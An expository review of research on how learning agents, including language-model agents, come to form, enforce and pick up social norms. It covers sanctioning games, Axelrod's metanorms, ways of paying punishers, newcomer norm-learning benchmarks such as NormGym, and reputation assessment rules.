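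Blue is a poor colour for the group to agree on, but agreeing on it is still much better than not agreeing. At the published growth rates, if agents eat berries as soon as they grow, a field split evenly among the three colours yields about 123 berries in 1,000 steps, while a field of one colour yields about 369. The mixed field would be worth about 205 points to the group even if every red and green berry went to an agent that prefers that colour. An all-blue field would be worth 369 points, and an all-red or all-green field would be worth about 553 if the berries were shared evenly.

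Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so a grey agent has probably been eating without planting. In early versions of the game, hard-working agents also turned grey when one colour dominated and little was left to replant. They unexpectedly learned to keep recolouring berries so that the others would not mistake them for free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

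In 20 runs, agents with the classifier and intrinsic reward planted more uniformly than the comparison agents. On average, the most common colour rose above half of the field. The group also earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment and leaving out the intrinsic reward. The number of hits hardly changed. Agents in both groups also hit others to move them away from berries, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they hit and when.

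The second environment, Clean Up with a start-up problem, has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if agents concentrate on removing one kind, and cleaning both equally is no better than not cleaning. Here too, an agent would prefer to eat apples while others clean. In ten runs, agents with the classifier concentrated more on one kind of pollution, punished more often, and earned considerably more than the comparison agents.

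Vinitsky and colleagues attribute these results to a "bandwagon effect". At first, agents explore and fire more or less at random, but by chance they hit some kinds of agent slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this difference, and the intrinsic reward encourages agents to punish in the same way, which makes the pattern stronger and easier to predict. Similar feedback helps the drivers agree on a side of the road, but they need no additional reward for copying the majority. Weighting punishments and non-punishments equally probably strengthens the bandwagon effect, because even a small difference in the rate of punishment can then cross the classifier's threshold.

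This process does not favour the best outcome. If many agents happen to plant blue early on while the group punishes free-riders, the classifiers learn to approve of blue planters, and the group can settle on blue even though none of its members prefers it. This happened in several runs. The field in those runs later drifted slightly, perhaps because no agent had a taste for blue, but it did not return to red or green.

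Uniform planting alone could be just a convention, so the researchers also measured how likely agents of each colour were to be hit. They compared agents showing the dominant colour with grey agents and with those showing the second most common colour. Deviating raised an agent's risk of being hit more with the classifier than without it, so agents with the classifier could learn from punishment both to start planting and to keep to the group's colour. This is close to Axelrod's test for a norm, since most agents act in a certain way and those who don't are punished.

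### How much depends on the classifier

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers early, once they predicted punishments accurately. This happened after 50 million steps in Clean Up. For Allelopathic Harvest, the paper gives 50 million steps in one place and 100 million in another. The agents kept learning how to punish and comply, but the classifiers they used to predict what the group disapproved of no longer changed.

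Vinitsky and colleagues tested how much this and two other choices mattered in Clean Up, with ten runs for each.

| Change | Effect on the group's earnings |
|---|---|
| Classifiers never stop learning | Rose sharply at first, then fell quickly |
| Agents learn only from punishments they observe themselves | Lower than with public sanctions, but better than without a classifier |
| α and β both set to 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower, but still better than without a classifier |

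The researchers could not establish why the classifiers had to stop learning, but they suggest two possible reasons. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, so the classifiers may stop labelling it as disapproved, and it may return. Alternatively, agents may still hit cooperators while exploring. When hardly any free-riders are left, most of the agents hit are cooperators, so the classifiers may learn to label cooperation as disapproved. Freezing the classifiers avoids both problems, but the designer then has to decide when the norm is ready, and the agents can't revise their classification if circumstances change.

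The test with equal rewards changed two things at once. It removed the heavier penalty for punishing against the group's judgement, and it also made that penalty smaller than the value of an apple. An agent could then profit by hitting an innocent competitor if this gained it an extra apple. The result shows that the method tolerates this temptation, but it does not isolate the effect of the ratio between β and α. (In Allelopathic Harvest, where α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, both were smaller than the value of a berry anyway.)

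The classifier also depends on the colours that the designers gave the agents. Its only input is the image from just before a decision, so it can learn "punish grey agents" but not a norm about something an agent did earlier that left no visible trace. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips to extend the method to other norms.

### Learning from other agents' punishments

Köster and colleagues compare the marks in their experiment to the declarations of a "law speaker" in medieval Iceland, who could publicly declare an act unlawful but left enforcement to ordinary citizens. Later researchers gave agents similar authorities to consult. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) compares independent learners with and without an "altar" in their environment that shows which actions the group punishes. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes a village in which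 several chieftains announce every day which fruit to harvest. A language-model agent with a component for working out which chieftain the others obeyed generally followed that chieftain more than an agent without the component did. In both studies, an agent can look up the rule once it knows which source to consult.

Without an authority of this kind, agents must learn from punishment itself or, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) propose in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, infer the rules from how others behave. Recent studies have found that language models are not very good at this. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the work on silly rules, placed a newcomer in a grid world with five to nine scripted agents and an arbitrary hidden norm, such as a ban on using a particular door. After any violation, a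 red cross visible to everyone appeared on the offender.

The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm, then had to complete a task without breaking it. The best of the seven language models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being punished themselves, but they learned little from seeing others comply or receive punishment, and further training did little to improve this. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, used this kind of information best. The comparison is not quite fair, because those agents had a dedicated classifier and many millions of steps, while the newcomers had only a few minutes' worth of experience.

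In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), agents punish a newcomer by excluding it without explanation. The newcomer debates difficult exam questions with two other language-model agents, which share their reasoning only if it follows a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response." Following the norm therefore improves the newcomer's own answers. But newcomers given only the last ten debates in their prompt rarely followed the norm, even with a leading model. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped substantially, although how much depended on the model and the norm.

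The newcomers also copied habits that the others did not enforce. In one community, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Newcomers that followed the norm more closely tended to copy more of these habits, and they continued even when Wynn and colleagues penalised unnecessary copying. Köster and colleagues' agents were much less prone to this error because they had no tendency to imitate. They kept eating harmless berries unless they were punished for it.

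### What emerged in each study

Both DeepMind studies show that agents can learn to enforce and comply with norms from pixels and rewards alone. The studies differ in how much of the norm the researchers provided.

| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the group disapproves of | The researchers chose the taboo berries | Emerged from the agents' own punishments |
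| Evidence of an offence | A mark, which always means that punishment pays | Colours, whose meaning the agents learn |
| Reason to punish | 15 points from the environment | An intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does |
| How to punish | Learned | Learned |
| How to comply | Learned | Learned |

Retraining the agents in Köster and colleagues' experiment would never produce a taboo on a different berry. One of Anagnou and Salge's criteria for emergence is that a norm could have turned out otherwise, so by that criterion the content of this taboo did not emerge. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents meet the criterion more easily, because runs with the same rules ended with different colours. But the designers still limited the possible outcomes by making only certain kinds of work visible.

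The agents are motivated to agree with the group when they punish, and they comply with the resulting norm out of self-interest. Their classifiers estimate what others would disapprove of, so they play roughly the part of Bicchieri's normative expectations. In Allelopathic Harvest, comparison agents without this motive hit one another about as often, but their punishments did much less to bring the group together on one colour. The experiment shows how a shared motive can turn scattered aggression into a norm, but the designers supplied that motive rather than leaving the agents to discover it.

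## Who pays for enforcement?

An agent that punishes an offender usually gives something up, such as time or effort, or risks retaliation. The whole group benefits if the offender learns to behave, so each agent does best when somebody else does the punishing. Researchers call it second-order free-riding when an agent obeys the norm but leaves others to enforce it. If enough agents do this, offenders go unpunished and the norm decays. Köster and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding agents for punishing offenders, and Vinitsky and colleagues by adding an intrinsic reward.

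The norms game that Axelrod published in 1986 puts numbers on the problem. Twenty agents each get chances to defect. Defecting earns 3 points and costs each of the other 19 agents 1 point. Each of them notices with probability S, and a witness who punishes pays 2 points to take 9 from the defector. If witnesses punish with probability V, the defector's expected fine is

19 × 9 × S × V = 171SV

An agent no longer gains by defecting when the expected fine exceeds 3 points, which happens once SV is above about 1.8 per cent. If each agent has an even chance of noticing a defection, witnesses need to punish only about 3.5 per cent of the defections they see. A single agent that punishes every defection it sees is also enough, because it imposes an expected fine of 4.5 points.

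An agent that punishes loses 2 points each time and saves only 1 point for each defection it prevents, so every punishment has to prevent two later defections for the agent to break even. Bystanders save the same amount without losing any points to punishing. Even a punisher that comes out ahead therefore earns less than neighbours who never punish, and a population whose members copy the highest earners will tend to lose its punishers.

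### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod simulated this process over generations. Each agent had a boldness, which set how high a chance of detection it would risk, and a vengefulness (the V above). Agents knew the chance of detection at each opportunity to defect, and it varied between opportunities. After every four rounds, the most successful agents left two offspring with the same strategy and the least successful left none, with occasional random mutations. Five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but Axelrod concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) confirmed this in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

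Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. Punishing and being punished take away the same number of points as before, so a witness who does nothing saves 2 points but risks a 9-point penalty from each of 18 other agents. The norm became established in all five of his runs with the metanorm.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but in longer runs the norm usually collapsed, partly because it had succeeded. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on an agent's payoff, so its average level can drift down by chance. If an agent then defects, there may be too few punishers left to enforce the norm.

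The few defections that still occur are also unlikely to be seen, and an agent that ignores one is just as unlikely to be noticed. Even if everyone else always punishes, the expected fine for ignoring a defection is 162S points. When S is below about 1.2 per cent, this is less than the 2 points the agent saves by not punishing.

The norm became more durable when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, and it held in almost all runs. Agents took larger risks for the higher reward, so others saw more defections and had more chances to punish anyone who ignored a defection.

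Other changes destroyed the norm. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo considered this unrealistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who didn't grumble. When an agent is punished for failing to punish, both it and its punisher lose points. The norm quickly collapsed when they divided both losses by ten. The same happened when they chose parents by repeatedly drawing two agents at random and copying the higher earner, although this is as reasonable a way to model success as Axelrod's.

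Another weakness of the metanorm is that the same vengefulness governs both the punishment of defectors and the punishment of agents who fail to punish them. If agents could separate the two, they could punish defectors but leave it to others to punish the agents who don't. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last in that case.

Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, argue that Galan and Izquierdo's results depend on particular assumptions too. They also object that Axelrod's agents copy strategies that would normally be private and know about every violation and punishment, which is unrealistic in settings such as a file-sharing network. In their version, agents learn by reinforcement and can punish a witness for doing nothing only if they saw the original defection.

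### Paying the punisher

A good reputation might make up for what an agent loses by punishing, if other agents preferred partners who punish cheats. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this with populations of five agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent used separate neural networks to play, to punish and, in some populations, to choose partners. Direct punishment is punishment by an agent's own partner, and third-party punishment is punishment by an agent outside the game.

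Every agent had a public reputation score. Cooperating added 1 and defecting subtracted 1, while punishing a defector added 2 and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. Punishing cost the punisher 10 points and the target 3. The researchers then rewarded the punishment of defectors in one of two ways:

| Reward for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | What the populations learned |
|---|---|---|
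| 7 points | −3 | To defect and not to punish |
| 12 points | +2 | To cooperate |

This held for all six combinations that Dasgupta and Musolesi tried: direct punishment, third-party punishment or both, each with and without partner choice. A difference of five points in the reward therefore decided the outcome, and reputation could not make up for a loss of three points. This may be partly because, even when punishing was profitable, agents learned to choose cooperators but showed no general preference for punishers. With direct punishment, however, they did come to favour those who punished only defectors.

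The reward of 12 points is four times what the offender loses, so a fine alone could not cover it, and somebody outside the game has to supply the rest. In Köster and colleagues' scheme, the offender lost more than twice what the punisher gained, so the offender's loss could in principle cover the punisher's reward.

With the larger reward, the combinations differed much less. Third-party punishment produced slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. Partner choice raised cooperation a little under direct punishment, where about 10 per cent of agents still defected at the end, but slightly slowed the rise in cooperation under third-party punishment.

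The ranking by total reward was different. Populations with direct punishment and partner choice earned the most, and those with both kinds of punishment earned the least. At first, agents using direct punishment often hit cooperators, so agents had little reason to cooperate. After about 140 episodes they began to learn that hitting was worthwhile only against defectors, and cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350. By then they had stopped hitting cooperators, so they rarely punished anyone and lost few points to punishment.

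Agents using third-party punishment began to cooperate sooner but never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that these mistakes continued because defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish. Köster and colleagues' silly rule may have eased a similar shortage by giving agents more offenders to punish.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to direct punishment, because the gap may partly reflect what the agents knew. Agents in populations with third-party punishment could see reputations while playing, whereas those with only direct punishment saw just the previous moves. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each type of population the information that had produced the most cooperation in its earlier tests.

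### Building the punisher in

Rewarding agents for punishing can also backfire if they begin to punish for the reward alone. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested a method that rewards agents for punishing in line with the group, as Vinitsky and colleagues' design does. In a coin-collecting game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

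Tang and colleagues' own method gives no reward for punishing and sets the punishment by formula. Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. The network gives every action a probability, and an action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than random choice would give it, which is 25 per cent when there are four actions. If the network assigns the four actions 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent, the first receives the full fine, the second receives 60 per cent of it and the others receive none. The punisher's own loss shrinks in the same proportion.

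A second formula sets how often the agent punishes. The agent starts by punishing every defection, then compares successive periods to see whether the other agent is defecting less. The probability of punishment is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment appeared not to work. If it appeared to fail in three periods out of ten, the agent punishes 70 per cent of defections. Periods with hardly any defections count as successes, because the threat of punishment may be preventing defections.

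The researchers set the full fine by hand. In their public goods game, five agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If all four others fine a defector, each fine has to exceed 0.1 to make contributing worthwhile. In simulations, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every tested loss to the punisher, up to 1.4 points. A fine of 0.2 worked only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4.

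In the theoretical argument, the reward an agent loses by punishing others cancels out, because the agent loses it whether or not it contributes. This holds only because the agent can't choose to stop punishing. An agent that could switch off the formula could avoid this loss and still benefit from the other agents' punishments, so the method does not explain why self-interested agents would keep using it.

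Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four grid worlds, where the punisher lost as much reward as the agent it fined. The table gives the group's total reward, not counting either loss.

| Version | Coins | Clearing snow | Hunting stags | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Always punishes defections | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained detection network | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |

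Recognising defection was essential, but adjusting how often to punish it made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. Adjusting it did help against scripted opponents that defected whatever happened, because the agent gradually stopped wasting points on punishing them. Ordinary learners that could also choose to punish did not learn to do so effectively in these games.

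A fine that deters defection now may become too small if rewards later rise. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed fines by having agents compare their rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. If a defector repeatedly gets 0 while its partner gets −3, the reply is −3. The defector then loses 3 points and the partner gains 3, which reverses their positions. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the transfer also grows tenfold.

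The method maintained cooperation while the researchers changed the scale of rewards during training, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. A rival method with fixed transfers did about as well under constant rewards, but its agents cooperated much less in all but one of the tests with changing rewards. The method penalises the offender and compensates the victim, so the victim loses nothing by enforcing the norm. However, the agents have to follow the protocol honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could penalise an innocent agent.

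### Cheaper signals

If an agent in Axelrod's game lost 0.1 points for each rebuke instead of 2, it would break even by preventing one defection for every ten rebukes. Agents may also lose little by refusing to deal with an offender. But mild disapproval may not change anyone's behaviour.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated a pandemic with 100 Q-learners and a built-in norm that infected agents must stay out of public places. They compared three signals. A "sanction" was forced quarantine, a "tell" was an explicit warning about it, and a "hint" was a sign of disapproval, such as coldness, from which the offender had to infer the norm. The learning rule gave a tell half the weight of a sanction and a hint 30 per cent. The total frequency of signals was the same in every society except one that had no signals.

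| Society | Signals and how often agents used them | Infected agents who stayed home | Vaccinated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | None | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Penalty | Quarantine 38% | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Tell | Quarantine 20%, warnings 18% | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Emote | Quarantine 20%, expressed emotions 18% | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Hint | Quarantine 20%, hints 18% | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Replacing half of the quarantines with milder signals hardly changed how many infected agents stayed at home. Some mild signals also made the norm emerge sooner, since the Emote and Hint societies passed the 90 per cent threshold before the others. Vaccination became a second norm in the Hint society, although nobody had required it. It was much less common in the other societies with quarantine, perhaps because the original norm also barred infected agents from the clinic and agents sometimes mistook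 healthy visitors for infected ones.

The mildness of the hints may not have caused the improvement. Agents in the Hint society felt guilt or pleasure about their own conduct and also treated each hint as a forecast of punishment. Agents in the Emote society had only the feelings, and those in the Tell society had only the forecast. No society combined the feelings with explicit warnings, so the Hint society may have done well because its agents had both the feelings and a forecast.

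The experiment also did not test whether agents would make the effort to signal. Senders lost nothing by signaling, and Tzeng and colleagues fixed how often agents did it. All signals were honest, and every society that used mild signals also had quarantine as a backup.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reward punishers | Whoever funds the reward, possibly the offender | Someone can distinguish justified punishments from unjustified ones and pay only for the first |
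| Build in a motive or rule | The punisher | Agents keep it even when they would earn more without it |
| Punish non-punishers | Those who punish offenders and those who punish bystanders | Others can see who let an offence pass, and agents enforce both duties |
| Use cheaper signals | The sender, but only slightly | Offenders understand the signal and have a reason to care |
| Make offenders compensate victims | The offender | Agents report honestly and accept the transfer |

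A designer who controls all the agents can give them a rule for punishing, as Tang and colleagues did. In an open system, where agents belong to different owners, an owner could remove the rule to spare its agents the burden of punishing. Rewarding punishers is more practical in such a system if an operator can fund the rewards and check that they are deserved, but if the checks are poor, agents have a reason to accuse the innocent.

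## How does a newcomer learn the norms of an existing group?

In an open system, new agents keep joining groups that already have conventions and norms. A newcomer has often trained through self-play, in a simulation where copies of itself play all the other agents. Self-play works well for two-player games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy in such a game is safe against any opponent. Coordination games, however, can have several incompatible equilibria. Agents that train together may all learn to drive on the right and never crash, but if one of them joins a group that drives on the left, it collides and loses a point every time it meets another driver. It could keep learning after it arrives, but only by colliding with others.

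### Adding observations to self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave agents a few observations of a group before they joined it. Each observation paired a situation with the action a group member took in it. The researchers assumed that the group had already settled on an equilibrium. A few examples may be enough to show an agent which one, though they are too few to teach it a whole skill such as driving.

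In principle, an agent could list every equilibrium and choose the one that best fits the observations, but complex games have far too many. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead trained each simulated agent to maximise

expected reward + λ Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, the sum runs over the observed pairs, and λ sets their weight. The second term has the most effect where the agent disagrees with the group. Raising the probability of an observed action from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the sum, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. The simulated partners have the same kind of term, so the newcomer practises with agents that also tend to follow the group's convention.

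This matters most early in training, when chance can decide which convention wins. Suppose ten simulated drivers each start on a random side of the road, and the side with more drivers becomes the convention, with a coin toss to break ties. Each side then wins half the time. If observations lead two of the drivers to start on the left, left wins about 75 per cent of the time. With four such drivers, it wins about 94 per cent of the time.

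A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied a simplified learning rule in games where a convention becomes more attractive as others move towards it. They proved that starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, and that some observations enlarge it. Forcing agents to copy the observations permanently is riskier. If one of five agents must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, a split that would not last if the fifth could switch. In the experiments, keeping λ fixed at 1 didn't seem to cause this problem.

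The first experiment was a traffic game in which ten agents crossed a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Ordinary self-play produced left-driving in some runs and right-driving in others. Self-play augmented with 20 observations, two for each agent, found the convention of the group the newcomer was about to join. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

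In the second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents trained separately communicated badly. Imitation was enough for a speaker, which has to learn only three symbols. Imitation failed for listeners, which also have to learn how to move, but augmented self-play worked for them with relatively few observations.

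In the third game, two agents could each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary learners always settled on plants, the safer but worse convention. After a moderate number of observations of a hunter, agents often learned to hunt, and they earned more than pairs that had trained together without observations. (Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to train the hunter in the first place.)

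Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied a similar idea to human traffic. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained agents through the equivalent of 63 years of self-play, penalising them for departing from the imitator's choices. The agents caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of tests among replayed recordings of human traffic, compared with 2.1 per cent for agents trained by self-play alone and 1.6 per cent for an imitation method trained on 52 days of recordings.

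However, the agents with human data left the road more often (1.4 against 0.6 per cent), so the share of trips without either kind of failure stayed at about 97 per cent. The replayed drivers also couldn't react to the agent, so it is unclear how well real drivers would coordinate with it.

### When the task reward is not enough

A well-chosen reward might make observations unnecessary. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (2026), using another game of chicken in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. The first to cross earned 50 points, and players lost points by changing speed. A collision left the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

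The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between people and compared the successful ones with the failures. They derived three principles, which they call social norms:

- It should become clear early on who will cross first.
- One player should press ahead while the other yields.
- The player with the better starting position or speed should usually go first, and vehicles have some priority over pedestrians.

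The third principle coordinates agents, much as a traffic light coordinates drivers. Policies without it scored lower when they played copies of themselves.

Yang, Liu and colleagues then trained two reinforcement learners, both starting from a policy that imitated human players. One received rewards only for its own results, while the other also received rewards for predictable outcomes and for a balance between pressing ahead and yielding. By the end of training, the estimated collision probability was about 0.15 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first agent still scored fairly well, but its partners did badly.

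This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms. The second agent was also rewarded for the two players' combined welfare, and its penalty for likely collisions was twice as large, so either change could have made it safer. The researchers had also identified the norms themselves and written them into its reward, so the agent did not discover them.

Imitation didn't fully recover the norms either. Agents that only copied human play scored lower than agents given the principles. Agents that copied only the best rounds did worse than agents that copied every round, probably because they never saw players recover from a bad start. The reinforcement learners played only against other programs, but people did play with a policy copied from a language model that had the three principles in its prompt. These mixed pairs scored 43 per cent more than pairs of people.

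### Inferring rules from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed agents that assume the others share a set of rules and try to work out what those rules are. The researchers supplied 68 candidate rules for a world with apple orchards and a river that needs cleaning. These include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's land, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

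An agent assigns a probability to each rule and updates it whenever it sees somebody act. Suppose a newcomer starts with a probability of 0.1 that taking apples from another's land is forbidden. It sees a neighbour walk around such an apple, which has a probability of 0.9 if the rule holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

A second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.9 and a third to about 0.99. In the experiments, agents started at 0.05 and adopted a rule at 0.95, so they would also need three such observations.

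The newcomer estimates how likely an action is under each hypothesis by calculating what a self-interested agent would do with and without the rule. An agent is unlikely to walk around a nearby apple unless a rule forbids taking it, so seeing this makes the rule more probable. Crossing an empty field is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves the rule's probability unchanged. The newcomer can therefore learn the rule by watching others comply, without seeing anyone punished.

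In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. The table gives averages for the rules to which the newcomer assigned a probability of at least 0.95.

| Steps observed | Share of the group's rules it had learned | Share of its adopted rules that the group really had |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The newcomer learned this much in 300 steps, while the punishment-based learners needed millions, but more observation also produced more false rules. Some nearly duplicated real rules, and others came from coincidences. For example, the group kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and concluded that this was forbidden. The newcomer also underestimated a real rule. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner but often struggled to catch up with one, and after 300 steps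 the newcomer gave this duty a probability of only 0.4.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules could outlast the agents that first held them. Three of six agents began with knowledge of the rules, and a novice replaced each agent when it died. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Novices saw less evidence of obligations because only the two agents in a given role could demonstrate that role's obligations, while any agent could demonstrate a prohibition. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, so they often abandoned long tasks halfway, which left novices with even less evidence.

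New rules emerged without any punishment among three agents that started with none. An agent would occasionally try out a rule that it considered unlikely. The others saw behaviour that fitted the rule, judged the rule more likely and began to follow it more often. A useful duty to clean the river was one of the most common results, emerging in 8 of 13 runs. But a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty was just as common, and in 6 runs the agents came to believe that nobody may move while facing east.

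Useless rules could last because the designers had made agents dislike breaking any rule they believed in. An agent lost 1 point for breaking a prohibition, as much as it gained from an apple. Agents without this motive could learn the same rules and ignore them. Unlike Köster and colleagues' silly rules, these rules didn't give agents useful practice in punishing.

### Learning from visible violations

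*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing whom the group sanctions. NormGym, the grid world in which a red cross marks every offender, tests almost exactly this conjecture. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms about where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and how they share seats and doors. In each test, the shortest route to the newcomer's two goals broke the norm, and the newcomer failed if it broke the norm even once.

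| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller language models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| Deep Q-learners | 8.0–12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. The human figure uses the best of about four attempts at each of 25 norms, not the average, because Li and colleagues mainly wanted to check that the tasks were solvable.

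The Q-learners trained separately on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed the task almost every time in the familiar layout. With penalties, they spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of episodes they never moved. They had apparently learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves were allowed.

The stronger language models improved their beliefs about the norm mainly in the first 50 steps, then made little progress even though they kept breaking it. They made especially little use of other agents' behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another group. NormGym marks every violation, so a single unmarked move should have ruled this out. But the model saw 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without a penalty, and revised this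 belief only after it was penalised itself.

The language models' beliefs, like those of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, included rules that did not exist. These made up 43 per cent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, but it still achieved the best score, perhaps because obeying an unnecessary rule often does little harm.

Li and colleagues also checked whether success came from imitation. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers copied such habits much more readily, possibly because the red cross in Li and colleagues' study identifies a particular move, while a refusal to reply could be a response to anything in the message. Wynn and colleagues found some evidence that newcomers copied less when they paid attention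 to which messages the group had rejected.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the newcomer must be able to observe | What the designer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented self-play | Some of the group's actions and the situations in which they occurred | A realistic simulator |
| Bayesian rule induction | Others' behaviour, including compliance | A language of possible rules, a model of what others want and a motive to comply |
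| Learning from violations, as in NormGym | Sanctions against itself or others | Room to make mistakes |
| Rewards for following norms | The quantities that the reward measures | The norms themselves |

Augmented self-play suits conventions that rarely change, because the agent has to retrain when they do. Bayesian learners can adapt without retraining, but only to rules that their rule language can express. Language models can describe almost any rule, and in NormGym they only lost points when they broke a norm while learning. On a real road or in a hospital, the first violation may already do too much harm, so learning from other agents' behaviour matters more there. In a group that keeps reputations, a newcomer also has to learn which actions earn a good one.

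## Does a reputation system make learning agents cooperate?

In a group that keeps reputations, an agent can punish a cheat by refusing to help it. The punisher keeps the points it would have lost by helping, so this kind of enforcement doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to lose points. But to an onlooker who sees only the refusal, the punisher looks like another cheat. Whether the punisher's reputation suffers depends on the group's assessment rule, which assigns good or bad reputations based on observed actions.

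### Four ways to judge a refusal

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced the simplest rule, image scoring, in 1998. Under it, a donor who helps always gets a good reputation, and a donor who refuses always gets a bad one. Under other rules, the donor's new reputation also depends on the recipient's reputation. Two actions and two reputations make four cases, and each rule labels each case good or bad, so there are 16 possible rules. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes four that researchers often study. The table shows the donor's new reputation in each case. The codes list the entries from left to right, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

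| Assessment rule | Refuses a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Helps a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging (1001) | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing (1011) | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Image scoring (0011) | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning (0001) | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

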